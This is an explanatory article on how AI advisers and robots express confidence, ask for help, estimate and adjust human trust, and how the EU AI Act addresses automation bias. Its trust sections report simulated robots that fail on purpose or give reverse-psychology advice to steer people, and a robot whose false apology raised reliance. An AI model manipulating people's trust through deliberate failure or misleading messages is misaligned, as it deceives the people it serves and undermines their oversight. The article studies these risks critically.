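The harm is clearer when the adviser is less accurate than the person. Suppose a volunteer is 60% sure of each answer and right 60% of the time, so her confidence is perfectly calibrated. Her adviser states 90% every time but is right only 55% of the time, an ECE of 0.35. Under the rule, the team takes the adviser's answer in every disagreement, and its accuracy falls from 60% to 55%.

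The same adviser could have helped the volunteer if its stated confidence had shown when it was more likely to be right. Suppose that it is right 75% of the time in the fifth of cases where the camera has a clear view, and 50% of the time in the rest, which still averages 55%. If it stated those percentages as its confidence, the team would take its answer in the clear cases and the volunteer's in the others. If she is right 60% of the time in both, the team's accuracy would be 0.2 × 75% + 0.8 × 60% = 63%.

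The rule also works only if the person's confidence is independent of the advice. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), 812 people answered difficult questions about films, and advice from an AI nearly doubled the confidence they reported. A team should therefore record the person's confidence before the adviser speaks, as Nguyen and colleagues did.

### Which confidence to read from a language model

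The teleoperation adviser had one confidence rating for each answer, but there are several ways to judge a language model's confidence. Engineers can read the probabilities it assigns to possible next tokens (words or parts of words) or ask it to state a percentage, and listeners also infer confidence from the way it talks. A drone's model might assign 55% probability to the word "gully", state that it is 90% sure, and tell the volunteer to "head for the gully" without qualification. If she is 70% sure of the ridge, the rule would choose the ridge using the 55% figure and the gully using the 90% figure.

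A model's stated confidence sometimes conflicts with its token probabilities. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models, with three to nine billion parameters, stated close to the maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they were right or wrong. The spread of their token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones much better. However, developers of commercial models often withhold these probabilities, and the paper also cites earlier work in which models trained on human feedback had stated confidence that was better calibrated than their token probabilities. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes software that uses a model's internal activity to estimate how likely its answer is to be right, then adjusts that activity so that the stated confidence matches the estimate. This reduced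 calibration error in every model tested.

### How well stated confidence tracks accuracy

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions and asked them to state their confidence. The models averaged 88% confidence and 79% accuracy. They were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, as people tend to be.

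One set had models guess the age at which someone would die, given the person's sex and current age, and state the probability that the guess was close enough. The researchers calculated the true probability from official life tables. When the guess had to fall within a year, the models stated 34% on average, but the true figure was about 10%. Models that reason at length before answering were better calibrated on this set, with an average ECE of 0.04 compared with 0.15 for the others. The drone's model may be most overconfident about how long the missing hiker might survive overnight, because that is also a hard question.

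More recent models vary widely. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 of them on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, some of which nobody could answer without having been in a particular place. It used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. Someone who guesses among four options and states 25% confidence would score 0.1875. Five models did worse than that, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored best, at 0.103. The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so it does not isolate calibration. The only human comparison was one volunteer, who scored 0.105 with internet access and a minute per question.

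Discrimination, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones by confidence, also remains limited. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* reviews studies of factual questions, in which the probability that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one was mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. In its example, a model that stays silent when unsure would have to withhold more than half of its right answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5%. A drone that did the same would often withhold good advice from the volunteer.

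### How people hear uncertainty

People respond to expressions of uncertainty, but not always as designers want. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, had GPT-4o answer questions in five languages and include a phrase expressing a level of confidence. About 15% of its confidently worded answers were wrong, from 11% in English to 18% in Mandarin. They showed bilingual people hard geography questions with only the opening words of an answer, such as "I think it's", and asked whether they would rely on that answer or look it up.

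People relied most on plain statements, less on emphatic ones and least on hedged ones. Models seldom express uncertainty unless asked, so a drone's plain statement may sound surer than one that includes "definitely". The same people gave hedges less weight in Japanese than in English, so although GPT-4o hedged most in Japanese, its extra caution did not make Japanese the safer language.

Words such as "likely" are also imprecise. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites research in which people used or understood "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that language models assign higher probabilities to such words than people do. If a model uses the same scale to turn probabilities into words, a listener will infer a lower probability than the one the model put into words. A drone can avoid this by reading out the planner's number.

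In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), researchers matched how uncertain each explanation sounded to the model's own confidence. People's estimates of whether an answer was right then came closer to the model's actual accuracy, and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This held for all three models tested, but the benefit depends on the model's confidence being informative about whether its answers are right.

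### Turning uncertainty into a request for help

A robot can also act on its uncertainty without leaving a person to interpret it. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, built a planner called KnowNo that asks for clarification when several actions seem plausible. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that replaces a single answer with a set of answers and controls how often the set misses the right one. The method works as follows:

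1. A language model receives an instruction and a description of the scene, and writes four possible next actions, labelled A to D. The software adds E, "an option not listed here".
2. The software asks the model to choose a letter and records the probability it gives to each. Comparing letters avoids comparing whole sentences, whose probabilities depend heavily on their length.
3. Before using the robot, the researchers do the same for N example scenarios and mark the right option in each. Each example's score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right option, so a high score means the model did badly.
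4. They choose an acceptable failure rate, ε, and sort the scores from lowest to highest. The threshold q is the score at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up.
5. In a new scenario, the software keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q.
6. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

With 400 examples and a failure rate of 15%, q is the 341st score. Suppose that score is 0.80, so the software keeps options with a probability of at least 20%. Someone asks the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter. If the model gives 55% to the plastic bowl and 30% to the metal one, the software keeps both and the robot asks which to use. If the model gives 85% to the plastic bowl, the software keeps only that option and the robot uses it without asking.

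If the new scenario comes from the same distribution as the examples, the set will contain the right option with probability at least 1 − ε. The new score is then equally likely to fall at any position among the 401, so the chance that it is no higher than the 341st is at least 341/401, or just over 85%. This holds even if the model's probabilities aren't calibrated. A worse model produces larger sets, so the robot asks for help more often. In a kitchen task, KnowNo needed help in 67% of cases with Google's PaLM-2L and in 86% with GPT-3.5.

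The basic guarantee holds only on average across possible sets of examples and new scenarios, so Ren and colleagues used a stricter version that holds for 99% of such sets. For tasks with several steps, where one action affects the next scene, they treated each whole task as one example and scored it by the lowest probability the right option received at any step.

With KnowNo, a robot arm sorting toy food according to a simulated person's preferences succeeded in 74% of 50 trials, close to the 75% target, but it asked for help at least once in 92% of trials. Without help it succeeded in 38%. In the kitchen, where the target was 85%, the robot chose a correct plan 87% of the time but completed only 76% of tasks, because some movements failed and the guarantee does not cover such failures. The guarantee also assumes that the description of the scene is correct and that the person always answers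 correctly. If people chose the wrong option in a tenth of the kitchen requests for help, and the robot's sets of options were equally reliable whether or not it asked, the share of correct plans would fall from 87% to about 81%.

KnowNo has people advise the robot, but a search drone could use the same method to advise a volunteer. If the set contained only the gully, the drone would recommend searching there. If it also contained the ridge, the drone would tell her that it could not choose between them and that her own knowledge might settle it. The engineers would first need records of several hundred comparable searches in which someone eventually found the missing person.

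### What later planners changed

To reduce the number of requests for help, Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025), in *CoFineLLM*, trained a small planning model to produce smaller sets of options. Before training, the model was so often confidently wrong that it needed help at every step to reach a 95% target. Ordinary training on the task reduced requests to 12.7% of steps, and a penalty for sets with more than one option reduced them to 9.7%.

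Other papers address the assumption that the robot can do whatever it chooses. *LBAP* (2024) combines the language model's confidence with a check on whether an action is feasible. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) used software to predict the outcomes of several possible movements and describe them in words. A model that handles images and text then selected the outcomes that fitted the instruction, with "none of the above" as an extra option. If only that option remained, the robot asked a person to demonstrate the movement, since a clearer instruction would not have helped. In a task with a cup and two bins, people guided the robot 6% of the time, compared with 10% when they decided when to step in.

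### When good confidence is not enough

Informative confidence ratings help only if people use them. With the well-calibrated adviser, participants in the teleoperation study saw both confidence ratings before making their final choice, but still did worse than the simple rule. People who are asked for help in nine trials out of ten may also start to answer without looking closely. Ren and colleagues could not have shown this in their experiments because they assumed that people always answered correctly.

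The other condition for the guarantee is that the situation resembles the calibration data. If engineers collected all the examples in clear weather, the guarantee would not apply in fog. An average can also hide poor performance in some situations. If one search in five takes place in fog, a drone whose sets contain the right place 90% of the time in clear weather and 65% of the time in fog still meets an 85% target overall.

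A change of setting does not always cause failure. When Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros tested their planner on 80 missions with new objects and a different layout, it still produced correct plans in 98% of them, with help when it requested it. But the method did not guarantee this result. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, 2026) proposes measuring the changed condition, such as traffic density, and using a generative model to produce new calibration data for it. A drone could measure visibility and recalibrate for fog, but this would not help with rocks still warm from the afternoon sun unless the engineers had thought to measure their temperature too.

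## Robots that estimate and adjust their teammate's trust

A drone's teammate can trust it too much or too little even when it states its confidence accurately. Some engineers have therefore written software that estimates how much a person trusts a robot and uses the estimate to choose the robot's next action. Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* with a robot arm that cleared a table with a person. The arm had no language model and could not speak.

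The table held three plastic water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. The robot reached for one object at a time, and the person could leave the object to the robot or step in and pick it up. The team earned points for each object the robot cleared, lost points if the robot dropped the can or the glass, and scored nothing when the person stepped in.

### Trust as a hidden state

The treasure-hunt drones planned with a Markov decision process, which assumes that the software knows the current state. In a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, part of the state is hidden. The software assigns a probability to each possible value of the hidden part and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after every observation. It then looks for the action with the highest expected total reward. An action with little immediate reward can still be worth taking if it reveals the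 hidden part or changes it usefully.

The table-clearing robot estimated the person's trust, which it could not observe directly, on a scale from 1 to 7. It based the estimate on which objects were left and whether the person stepped in.

This required one model of how trust changes and another of how it affects behaviour. Chen and colleagues built both from the responses of 222 online participants, who watched videos of the robot, chose whether to step in, and rated their trust after each object. Trust rose when the robot succeeded and fell when it failed, and the fall was steeper for people who had trusted it more. When the person stepped in, trust stayed level or fell slightly.

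In the model of behaviour, a person with more trust gives the robot a higher probability b of succeeding. The chance that they leave an object to the robot is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−v)), where v = b × (points for success) + (1 − b) × (points for failure).

The table lists the points for each object and the value of P for a person who thinks the robot will succeed half the time and one who thinks it will succeed 90% of the time.

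| | Robot succeeds | Robot fails | Left to the robot if b = 50% | Left to the robot if b = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 1 | 0 | 62% | 71% |
| Fish can | 2 | −4 | 27% | 80% |
| Wine glass | 3 | −9 | 5% | 86% |

Trust matters much more for the glass than for the bottles. A doubtful person will usually let the robot try a bottle, which gives it a chance to show what it can do, but will almost never let it try the glass.

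The model that included trust fitted people's choices slightly better than one without it (log-likelihoods of −153.4 and −156.4). But it had more adjustable parameters, so this is only weak evidence that tracking trust improves predictions.

### Bottles first, glass last

Chen and colleagues compared the trust-aware robot with one that ignored trust and reached for the most valuable object first. Neither robot dropped anything. The trust-aware robot began with the bottles and left the glass until last.

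In the online experiment, which had 201 participants, people stepped in 54% less often for the can and 31% less often for the glass when the robot was trust-aware. Another 20 people worked beside the real arm, and those with the trust-aware version never stepped in for the can and stepped in 71% less often for the glass. Teams with the trust-aware robot scored significantly more points in both experiments.

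Average trust did not differ significantly between the two robots, but people's trust at the moment the robot reached for the glass seems to have mattered. The other robot reached for the glass before anyone had seen it pick anything up.

These results concern under-reliance. The robot was perfect, so the team lost points every time a person stepped in, and more trust could only help. The experiments also didn't include a robot programmed always to take the safest object first, which might have done just as well without estimating anyone's trust.

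### Why the most trusted robot was not the best teammate

Chen and colleagues studied over-reliance only in simulation. They assumed the robot would drop the glass 90% of the time, so the team would lose 7.8 points on average by leaving the glass to it. They also cut the reward for a bottle to 0.3 points and let the robot fail on purpose. The simulated people responded according to the models learned from the online participants.

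The plan that maximised the team's score started with the can, to test the person's trust. If the person stepped in, their trust was probably already low, so the robot didn't need to lower it. If they left the can to the robot, it deliberately failed with the bottles to lower their trust, so that they were likely to step in when it reached for the glass.

A second plan maximised trust instead. It started with the glass, partly because people were most likely to step in at the beginning, and partly because an early failure would reduce trust less than a later one. Over 10,000 simulated runs of each, the plan that maximised the score averaged −1.36 points and the plan that maximised trust averaged −1.65. The difference is statistically reliable but small (about 0.06 standard deviations). It still shows that a robot can gain trust while becoming less useful.

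No participant encountered the robot that failed on purpose, so we don't know whether real people would have responded as the simulated ones did. The plan also depended on the software having the right failure rate. If engineers had entered 10% for a robot that dropped 90% of glasses, the robot could have followed the same method, building trust with the bottles and then dropping the glass.

Later researchers have applied the approach to other tasks. For example, *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) treats trust as a hidden state in a task where a robot moves through a shared workspace and a person may take over from it.

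### A running count of successes and failures

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, proposed a simpler way to estimate trust. They represent it with a Beta distribution, a probability distribution over the values from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. The predicted level of trust is the mean of the distribution,

trust = α / (α + β).

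Each success adds a weight w_s to α, and each failure adds a weight w_f to β. The starting values and the weights differ from person to person, and for most people a failure weighs more than a success.

Suppose the volunteer starts with α = 6 and β = 4, so her trust in the drone is 0.60. A success adds 1 to α and a failure adds 2 to β. After eight successes and two failures, α is 14 and β is 8, and her trust is 14/22, or 0.64. If she never learns of any failures and counts all ten recommendations as successes, α is 16, β is still 4, and her trust is 16/20, or 0.80, regardless of how many recommendations were correct.

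After a very large number of recommendations, trust in this model settles at

r × w_s / (r × w_s + (1 − r) × w_f),

where r is the drone's true reliability. This equals r only if the two weights are the same. With weights of 1 and 2, a drone that is right 80% of the time ends up with a trust of 0.67, so a person who sees every result trusts it too little. If she misses about 44% of its failures and counts them as successes, the two errors cancel and her trust settles at 0.80. If she misses more than that, she trusts it too much. (This treats a trust rating of 0.80 as equivalent to 80% reliability, which people filling in a questionnaire may not have in mind.)

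Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who had steered four simulated drones while looking for threats in the drones' images, with help from an imperfect detector. The participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials. To estimate each person's trust, the model learned from the other 38 people and that person's first ten ratings, then received one new rating every ten trials. Its typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models that the researchers had adapted to use the same information.

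This approach did not work for everyone. Guo and Yang describe some participants as "oscillators", whose trust swung widely, and others as "disbelievers", whose trust stayed low whatever the drones did. A robot that assumed disbelievers updated their trust rationally would keep trying to gain it through successes that had no effect.

The model also does not account for the order of events. Eight successes and two failures give 0.64 in any order. But Chen and colleagues cite experiments by Desai and colleagues in which early failures reduced trust much more than late ones.

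A bigger problem for the search is that the model assumes each result is clear and immediately available, which Guo and Yang list as a limitation. They give the example of a home robot that reminds an elderly person of a medical appointment without knowing that the doctor has moved it. The robot's advice looks like a success until the person arrives at the doctor's office and discovers the mistake.

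The robot's record of failures may also differ from what the person knows. If the drone's software logged two failures that the volunteer never heard about, it would estimate her trust at 0.64 when it was really 0.80, and might then fail to warn her. The software should count only the failures she knows about when it estimates her trust, but all of them when it estimates the drone's reliability.

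Someone who knows enough about a task can judge an adviser without being told which advice was wrong. In *Learning to Trust*, Asmar and Kochenderfer (2025) simulated this with the roles reversed, so that a software agent took suggestions from an adviser of unknown quality. In a game of chase with a poor adviser, an agent that did not account for the adviser's quality scored −13.7, worse than the −10.7 it scored with no advice. An agent that estimated the adviser's quality as it played scored −8.0. It could make that estimate because it calculated for itself how good each suggested move was likely to be. The volunteer has no such calculations for the gully, and Jones and colleagues' students had none for the helium balloon.

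### Warnings when people rely too much

A robot that can display or speak a message can use that to adjust trust instead of dropping a bottle. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, tested short warnings called trust calibration cues with 116 people online. Participants flew a simulated drone along a road and checked for potholes at up to 30 points. At each point, they could let the drone inspect the road or check a picture of it themselves. The drone was right 90% of the time in good weather and 50% in bad weather. The researchers designed the pictures so that people would be right more than 75% of the time.

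The software inferred over-trust from people's choices. Someone who hands the inspection to the drone presumably thinks it will do better than they would. If the drone is worse, they are trusting it too much. The software gave a cue when a person made this mistake and had also made it at at least one of the previous two points. Depending on the group, the cue was a red warning triangle, a falling tone, a cartoon drone with expressive eyes, or the message "This choice might not be a good idea."

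The screen showed the drone's reliability throughout, but people who received no cues did not change their behaviour when the weather turned bad. The cues changed people's choices, and one of the groups that received them became significantly better at telling potholes from clear road than the group without cues. This is direct evidence that a well-timed warning can reduce over-reliance when a constant display does not.

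The method has two weaknesses outside the laboratory. People may hand over a task because it is tedious, even when they know they would do it better. The software also needs accurate estimates of how well the drone and the person perform under current conditions. If warm rocks are causing errors in the drone's detector but the software still assumes the drone is 90% accurate, the cue will never appear.

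A robot's messages can also push people's reliance on it in the wrong direction. In *Trust Calibration and Trust Respect*, Perkins, Rezaei Khavas and Robinette (2021) ran an online search-and-rescue game with ten rounds. In each round, before seeing what the robot had found, participants decided whether to add its findings to the team's score. One robot gained points in every round, and another always lost them. From the third round on, some participants also received a message from the robot.

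The bad robot apologised and promised, "I will do better next round." The number of people who accepted its findings rose from 10 to 18, although it had lost points every time. The good robot warned that it would be unable to identify targets accurately in the next round, and the number who accepted its findings fell from 23 to 13. Both messages moved people away from what the robot's record supported.

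People ignored the messages after about two rounds, because they saw the score after every decision and could tell that the messages were wrong. A volunteer who doesn't see results might believe them for much longer. Perkins and colleagues call their results preliminary and report no significance tests. They also cite a second study by Okamura and Yamada in which verbal cues worked better than sounds or pictures, so verbal cues may also do the most harm when they are wrong.

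### Choosing when to give a cue

A drone that warned the volunteer about every recommendation would soon annoy her. Fukuchi and Yamada (2023), in *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction*, tried to give cues only when they would help. In their task, which involved no robot, people saw distorted text of the kind websites use to screen out automated visitors, and either typed it themselves or left it to an AI. The cue was the AI's confidence in its reading.

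For each image, the software predicted the probability that the person would rely on the AI with the cue and without it. It showed the cue if that would bring the person's probability of relying on the AI sufficiently closer to the AI's probability of success. In one case, the AI had an 85% chance of success, and the software predicted a 35% chance that the person would rely on it without the cue and a 66% chance with it. The cue would narrow the gap from 50 points to 19, so the software showed it, and the person rightly chose the AI.

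The researchers trained the prediction software on the choices of 151 people and tested the method on 52 others. Those 52 people's decisions about when to use the AI stayed about as good when the software showed fewer cues. Decisions got worse when the software left out cues at random, but that result came from people in the earlier training stage, which makes the comparison less clean.

The software sometimes wrongly predicted whether people would rely on the AI. One man stopped using the AI after seeing it fail three times in a row, but the software still estimated a chance of about 96% that he would rely on it for the fifth image. The software gave no cue, and he turned down an answer that would have been right.

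Fukuchi and Yamada acknowledge that their method does not account for the person's own ability. That ability matters because, as in disagreements with the search drone, always following the more accurate party works better than relying on the AI in proportion to its chance of success. People who typed the text themselves were right 84% of the time, so they would do best never to use the AI for an image on which it had only a 60% chance of being right.

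### Keeping trust sufficient for the task

Cues are meant to fit the person's trust to the robot. Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, propose that a team should also be able to change how much trust the task requires. They aim for trust satisficing, which means keeping trust good enough for the task. If trust is too low, the robot can try to build or repair it, or people can take over more of the work so that the task requires less trust.

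Under the proposal, the team would survey members' trust before the mission, explain how the robots make decisions, and write a plan for who controls what under which conditions. For example, an unreliable drone near civilians would hand control back to a person, while a slow rover mapping an empty building could work alone. During the mission, software would estimate trust from signs such as how often people override a robot, and compare it with what the current task requires. Afterwards, the team would review the records to see whether a different response would have worked better.

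Researchers have tested only a small part of this. In an earlier study that Webb and Hunt describe, 22 participants each worked with two wheeled robots in an area of about 200 square metres while a tracking system recorded everyone's movements. In one condition, the researchers cut off communication with the robots. One participant said of the silent robot, "If that was a real gas leak, I'd be dead." Changes in trust correlated with how closely people's movements were synchronised with those of the robot they used most.

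That result suggests that software might detect a change in trust without a questionnaire. However, it is a correlation in a small group, and the lost communication could have affected both trust and movement. Nobody has tested the whole loop of estimating trust, comparing it with the task and handing over control. Webb and Hunt describe this loop as an outline and say that trust measures of this kind need more evidence.

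The proposal deals better with too little trust than with too much. A volunteer who trusts a failing drone completely has enough trust for any task, so a system that checked only for a shortfall would not intervene. Webb and Hunt do include "trust dampening", such as a timely warning that a task may be beyond the robot. To use it at the right time, the software would have to compare her trust with the drone's reliability as well as with the demands of the task.

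Handing over control also works differently when the robot is an adviser, because the volunteer already makes the final choice. The drone might give her more control by showing her the probability map without a recommendation, or by letting her direct its flight. Ren and colleagues' robots similarly ask for help when they are uncertain, but the drone could also hand over control when the volunteer's trust is low.

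### Is it manipulation?

A robot that drops bottles it could have carried gives its teammate false evidence about its ability, in order to change what they do without their knowledge. Many people would call that manipulation, even if it prevents a wine glass from being broken.

In *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, Guo, Shi and Yang (2021) showed how such behaviour can arise without anyone programming it. In their simulation, a robot scans buildings for threats and advises a person whether to put on heavy protective gear. In one version, they assumed that a person with low trust tends to do the opposite of what the robot recommends. Suppose her trust is 0.2, so she follows the advice 20% of the time and does the opposite 80%. If the robot's goal is to get her to wear the gear, it is then more likely to succeed by advising against it.

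When the software planned only for task reward, it deliberately made such recommendations. Guo and colleagues corrected this by adding a reward for gaining trust, and they reduced that reward over the mission. They report that the change lowered the team's performance only slightly. Both the problem and the correction appeared in simulations of people, which did not test whether real people respond to robots with reverse psychology.

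One reply to the objection is that people manage each other's trust all the time. A new colleague may take on easy jobs before asking for a hard one, and people don't usually call that deceit. The same reasoning applies to the robot that started with the bottles, because its successes were real, but not to a robot that fails on purpose. Even real successes can mislead, though. Someone who has watched a robot carry three plastic bottles may trust it with a glass, which puts her at greater risk if the robot handles glass badly.

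Another reply is that the robot and the person want the same thing. Chen and colleagues assume this, and they also assume that people will not expect a robot to deceive them on purpose. But a deliberate failure works only because people don't expect it. Assuming a shared goal also means assuming that whoever programmed the robot shares it. *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (2019) points out that if the robot's objective differs from the person's, the robot can exploit the person's trust. For example, a company that rents out search drones might prefer volunteers to keep following the drone's advice even when they would do better alone.

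*The Social Triad model of Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) discusses the view that deception comes from a robot's design, programming and circumstances of use, rather than from the robot itself. The paper argues that when people trust a robot's benevolence, they are trusting the people behind it. On this view, the designers are mainly responsible for the dropped bottles, but holding them responsible doesn't make the deception acceptable.

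A useful test of a method for adjusting trust is whether it would still work if the person knew about it. Someone who knows that a robot sometimes fails on purpose can no longer learn much from its failures. A warning that the robot drops nine glasses in ten still works when the person knows why the robot is giving it. Starting with easy objects also works, provided the person knows that they are easy.

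People might also trust a robot less if they discovered that it had misled them. In *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot* (2025), people rated a robot as less reliable, transparent, ethical and benevolent when it teased them with deceptive handovers than when it handed things over directly, though they enjoyed the teasing more and rated the robot as slightly more competent. The tricks were open and playful, so these results are only weak evidence of how people would react to finding out that a robot had misled them during a search.

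### What persuasive speech adds

A robot with a language model can say what it is bad at, which removes the best justification for failing deliberately. Talking is also a much easier way to change someone's trust. The robot arm had to succeed or fail with a real object to do that, whereas the bad robot in Perkins and colleagues' game gained followers by apologizing.

In Guo and colleagues' simulation, the robot could gain trust only by giving advice that turned out to be right, so rewarding trust also rewarded accuracy. If a robot could also gain trust through flattery or a confident explanation, the same reward would encourage those. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that training models to persuade made them somewhat less accurate, and a robot trained to reduce how often people overrule it might also become less accurate.

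People's expectations can be influenced even before the robot speaks. Webb and Hunt cite an experiment by Pataranutaporn and colleagues in which the way a language-model chatbot was described to people affected how trustworthy, empathetic and effective they found it. Webb and Hunt see such descriptions as a way to prepare a team for a mission. The descriptions could equally lead the team to trust a robot that performs poorly.

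None of the trust-estimating systems here used a language model to write its messages, so the risk of combining the two is inferred from separate findings, and no one has measured it. The cue experiments suggest a way to limit that risk. Okamura and Yamada's software determined when to warn people but did not compose the warning. A search drone could likewise use its estimate of the volunteer's trust to determine when to interrupt her with the planner's current figures. Its language model would not receive that estimate, so it could not tailor its arguments to how much she trusted the drone.

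## A legal duty to guard against automation bias, and work procedures that might meet it

Designers can mostly choose whether to address over-reliance, but that will soon change for some systems in the European Union. The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI according to the risk it poses, names automation bias in its rules on human oversight. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first time EU law has explicitly mentioned a cognitive bias.

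The rules are in Article 14 and apply to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The Act separates the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it. If it covered the search for the hiker, the drone's maker would be the provider and the rescue service the deployer. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the text as amended in July 2026, says that providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

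- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults
- "remain aware" that they may rely on its output automatically or too much, particularly when it makes recommendations for a person's decision
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely.

The volunteer on the hillside can already override the drone by staying on the ridge. Her difficulty is knowing when she should.

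Laux and Ruschemeier explain that deployers have their own duty under Article 26 to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

### Which robots and advisers the duty covers

An adviser can be high-risk because of its purpose. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive areas such as employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, so software that recommends which job applicants to interview could qualify. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the duty will apply to these systems from 2 December 2027. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it six days before that date.

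AI can also be high-risk because it is part of a physical product, such as a medical device. Under the European Commission's *Article 6*, in its May 2026 wording, this applies when the AI is a safety component of a product, or is itself a product, covered by the EU product laws listed in Annex I. The product must also require an independent safety assessment before sale. The high-risk rules apply to these systems from 2 August 2028.

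Many robots are machinery, which the Omnibus treats separately. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the Act's full high-risk rules will no longer apply directly to machines. Instead, the Commission must write equivalent requirements into machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. The exact oversight duty for a factory robot will therefore depend on those requirements.

The definition of a safety component matters for robots that give advice. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, defines the term to include any component whose failure endangers people or property. White & Case add that AI that only assists users does not automatically count if its failure creates no such risk. Software that stops a robot arm when a hand comes near would count. A voice assistant that suggests which pipe to fit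 next probably would not, but one that tells a worker it is safe to reach into the machine might.

The search drone is hard to classify. Aviation law covers it as an aircraft, but its advice about the gully has little to do with flying safely. Whether that advice falls under Annex III would depend on the provider's stated purpose. The simulated drone strikes are easier to classify, because the Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

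Annex III also has an exception for systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they do not materially influence a decision. Providers assess this themselves. Laux and Ruschemeier object that a system meant only to support a decision can end up determining it if people over-rely on the system. The Commission published draft guidelines on classification in May 2026. Under these guidelines, according to the legal news site Mondaq, having a person involved does not change whether a system is high-risk.

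### Awareness is not a measure of reliance

Article 14 requires that people be able to remain aware of automation bias, but it sets no limit on how much wrong advice they may accept. Laux and Ruschemeier fear that providers will try to meet this duty just by printing a warning. They argue that it should require measures that reduce the bias, since the Article requires oversight to be effective. The experiments support their argument. In Jones and colleagues' experiment, students rated the always-wrong adviser as unreliable, but most still took its advice.

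The duty is also hard to enforce, because awareness is a state of mind and a single bad decision does not prove bias. Even a long record may be inconclusive. Suppose a rescue service logs 100 recommendations, 10 of them wrong, and its volunteers followed five of the wrong ones. The 95% confidence interval for how often they accept wrong advice is about 19% to 81%. The service would learn more from drills with planted errors.

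Such a record also requires someone to know the right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that people with the same figures may still disagree about whether a hiring outcome was fair. They expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could check, for instance, whether time stamps suggest that an overseer was paying too little attention.

Article 14 mentions over-reliance but not under-reliance. A provider could respond by making overseers doubt everything, and the deployer and the people affected would be harmed when overseers rejected good advice.

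EU data protection law comes closer to testing what people do. With some exceptions, it prohibits fully automated decisions about people. In a case about credit scores from the company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice asked whether the score had determined the final decision, even if a person could have decided differently. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an organisation could comply with Article 14 and still make decisions that count as automated under data protection law.

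Technical standards could define effective oversight in practical terms, but White & Case report that many standards and guidelines for high-risk systems are still in development. Spain's AI agency, AESIA, has a guideline on Article 14. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of possible tests, from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. Laux and Ruschemeier want standards to refer to the current state of research, so that the requirements change as the evidence does. They suggest that the "gold standard" could be testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias, but doubt that lawmakers will demand this for every high-risk system.

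### A second pair of eyes

Article 14 prescribes one specific procedure, for systems that identify people remotely from features such as their faces. Before a deployer acts on a match, at least two competent people must verify it separately. (Lawmakers can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.)

Other organisations could copy the procedure, but they would also reject more right matches. Suppose two reviewers judge independently, and each accepts 50% of wrong matches and 90% of right ones. Requiring both to accept a match cuts the share of wrong matches accepted from 50% to 25%, but raises the share of right matches rejected from 10% to 19%. If the same persuasive output sways both reviewers, the second check will catch fewer errors.

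### Making people think before they accept advice

An organisation could also use cognitive forcing, which means designing a task so that people have to think before they accept advice. The system might delay its recommendation, or leave it out and give only the supporting information. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) cite earlier research that found such methods effective at engaging people. Their own online experiment, with 400 people and no robot, compared three ways of presenting advice from the language model GPT-4o.

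Participants answered two logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They answered each question alone, saw the model's advice, and answered again. Good and bad advice were about equally common, and correct answers earned a small bonus. One group saw ordinary advice with an explanation, and the others saw one of these versions:

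- **Disclaimer:** the advice ended with a reminder that began, "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem".
- **Highlighting:** red or pink marked words to which the model had given a low probability.
- **Hidden answer:** the advice gave the reasoning but left out the conclusion, so people had to work it out.

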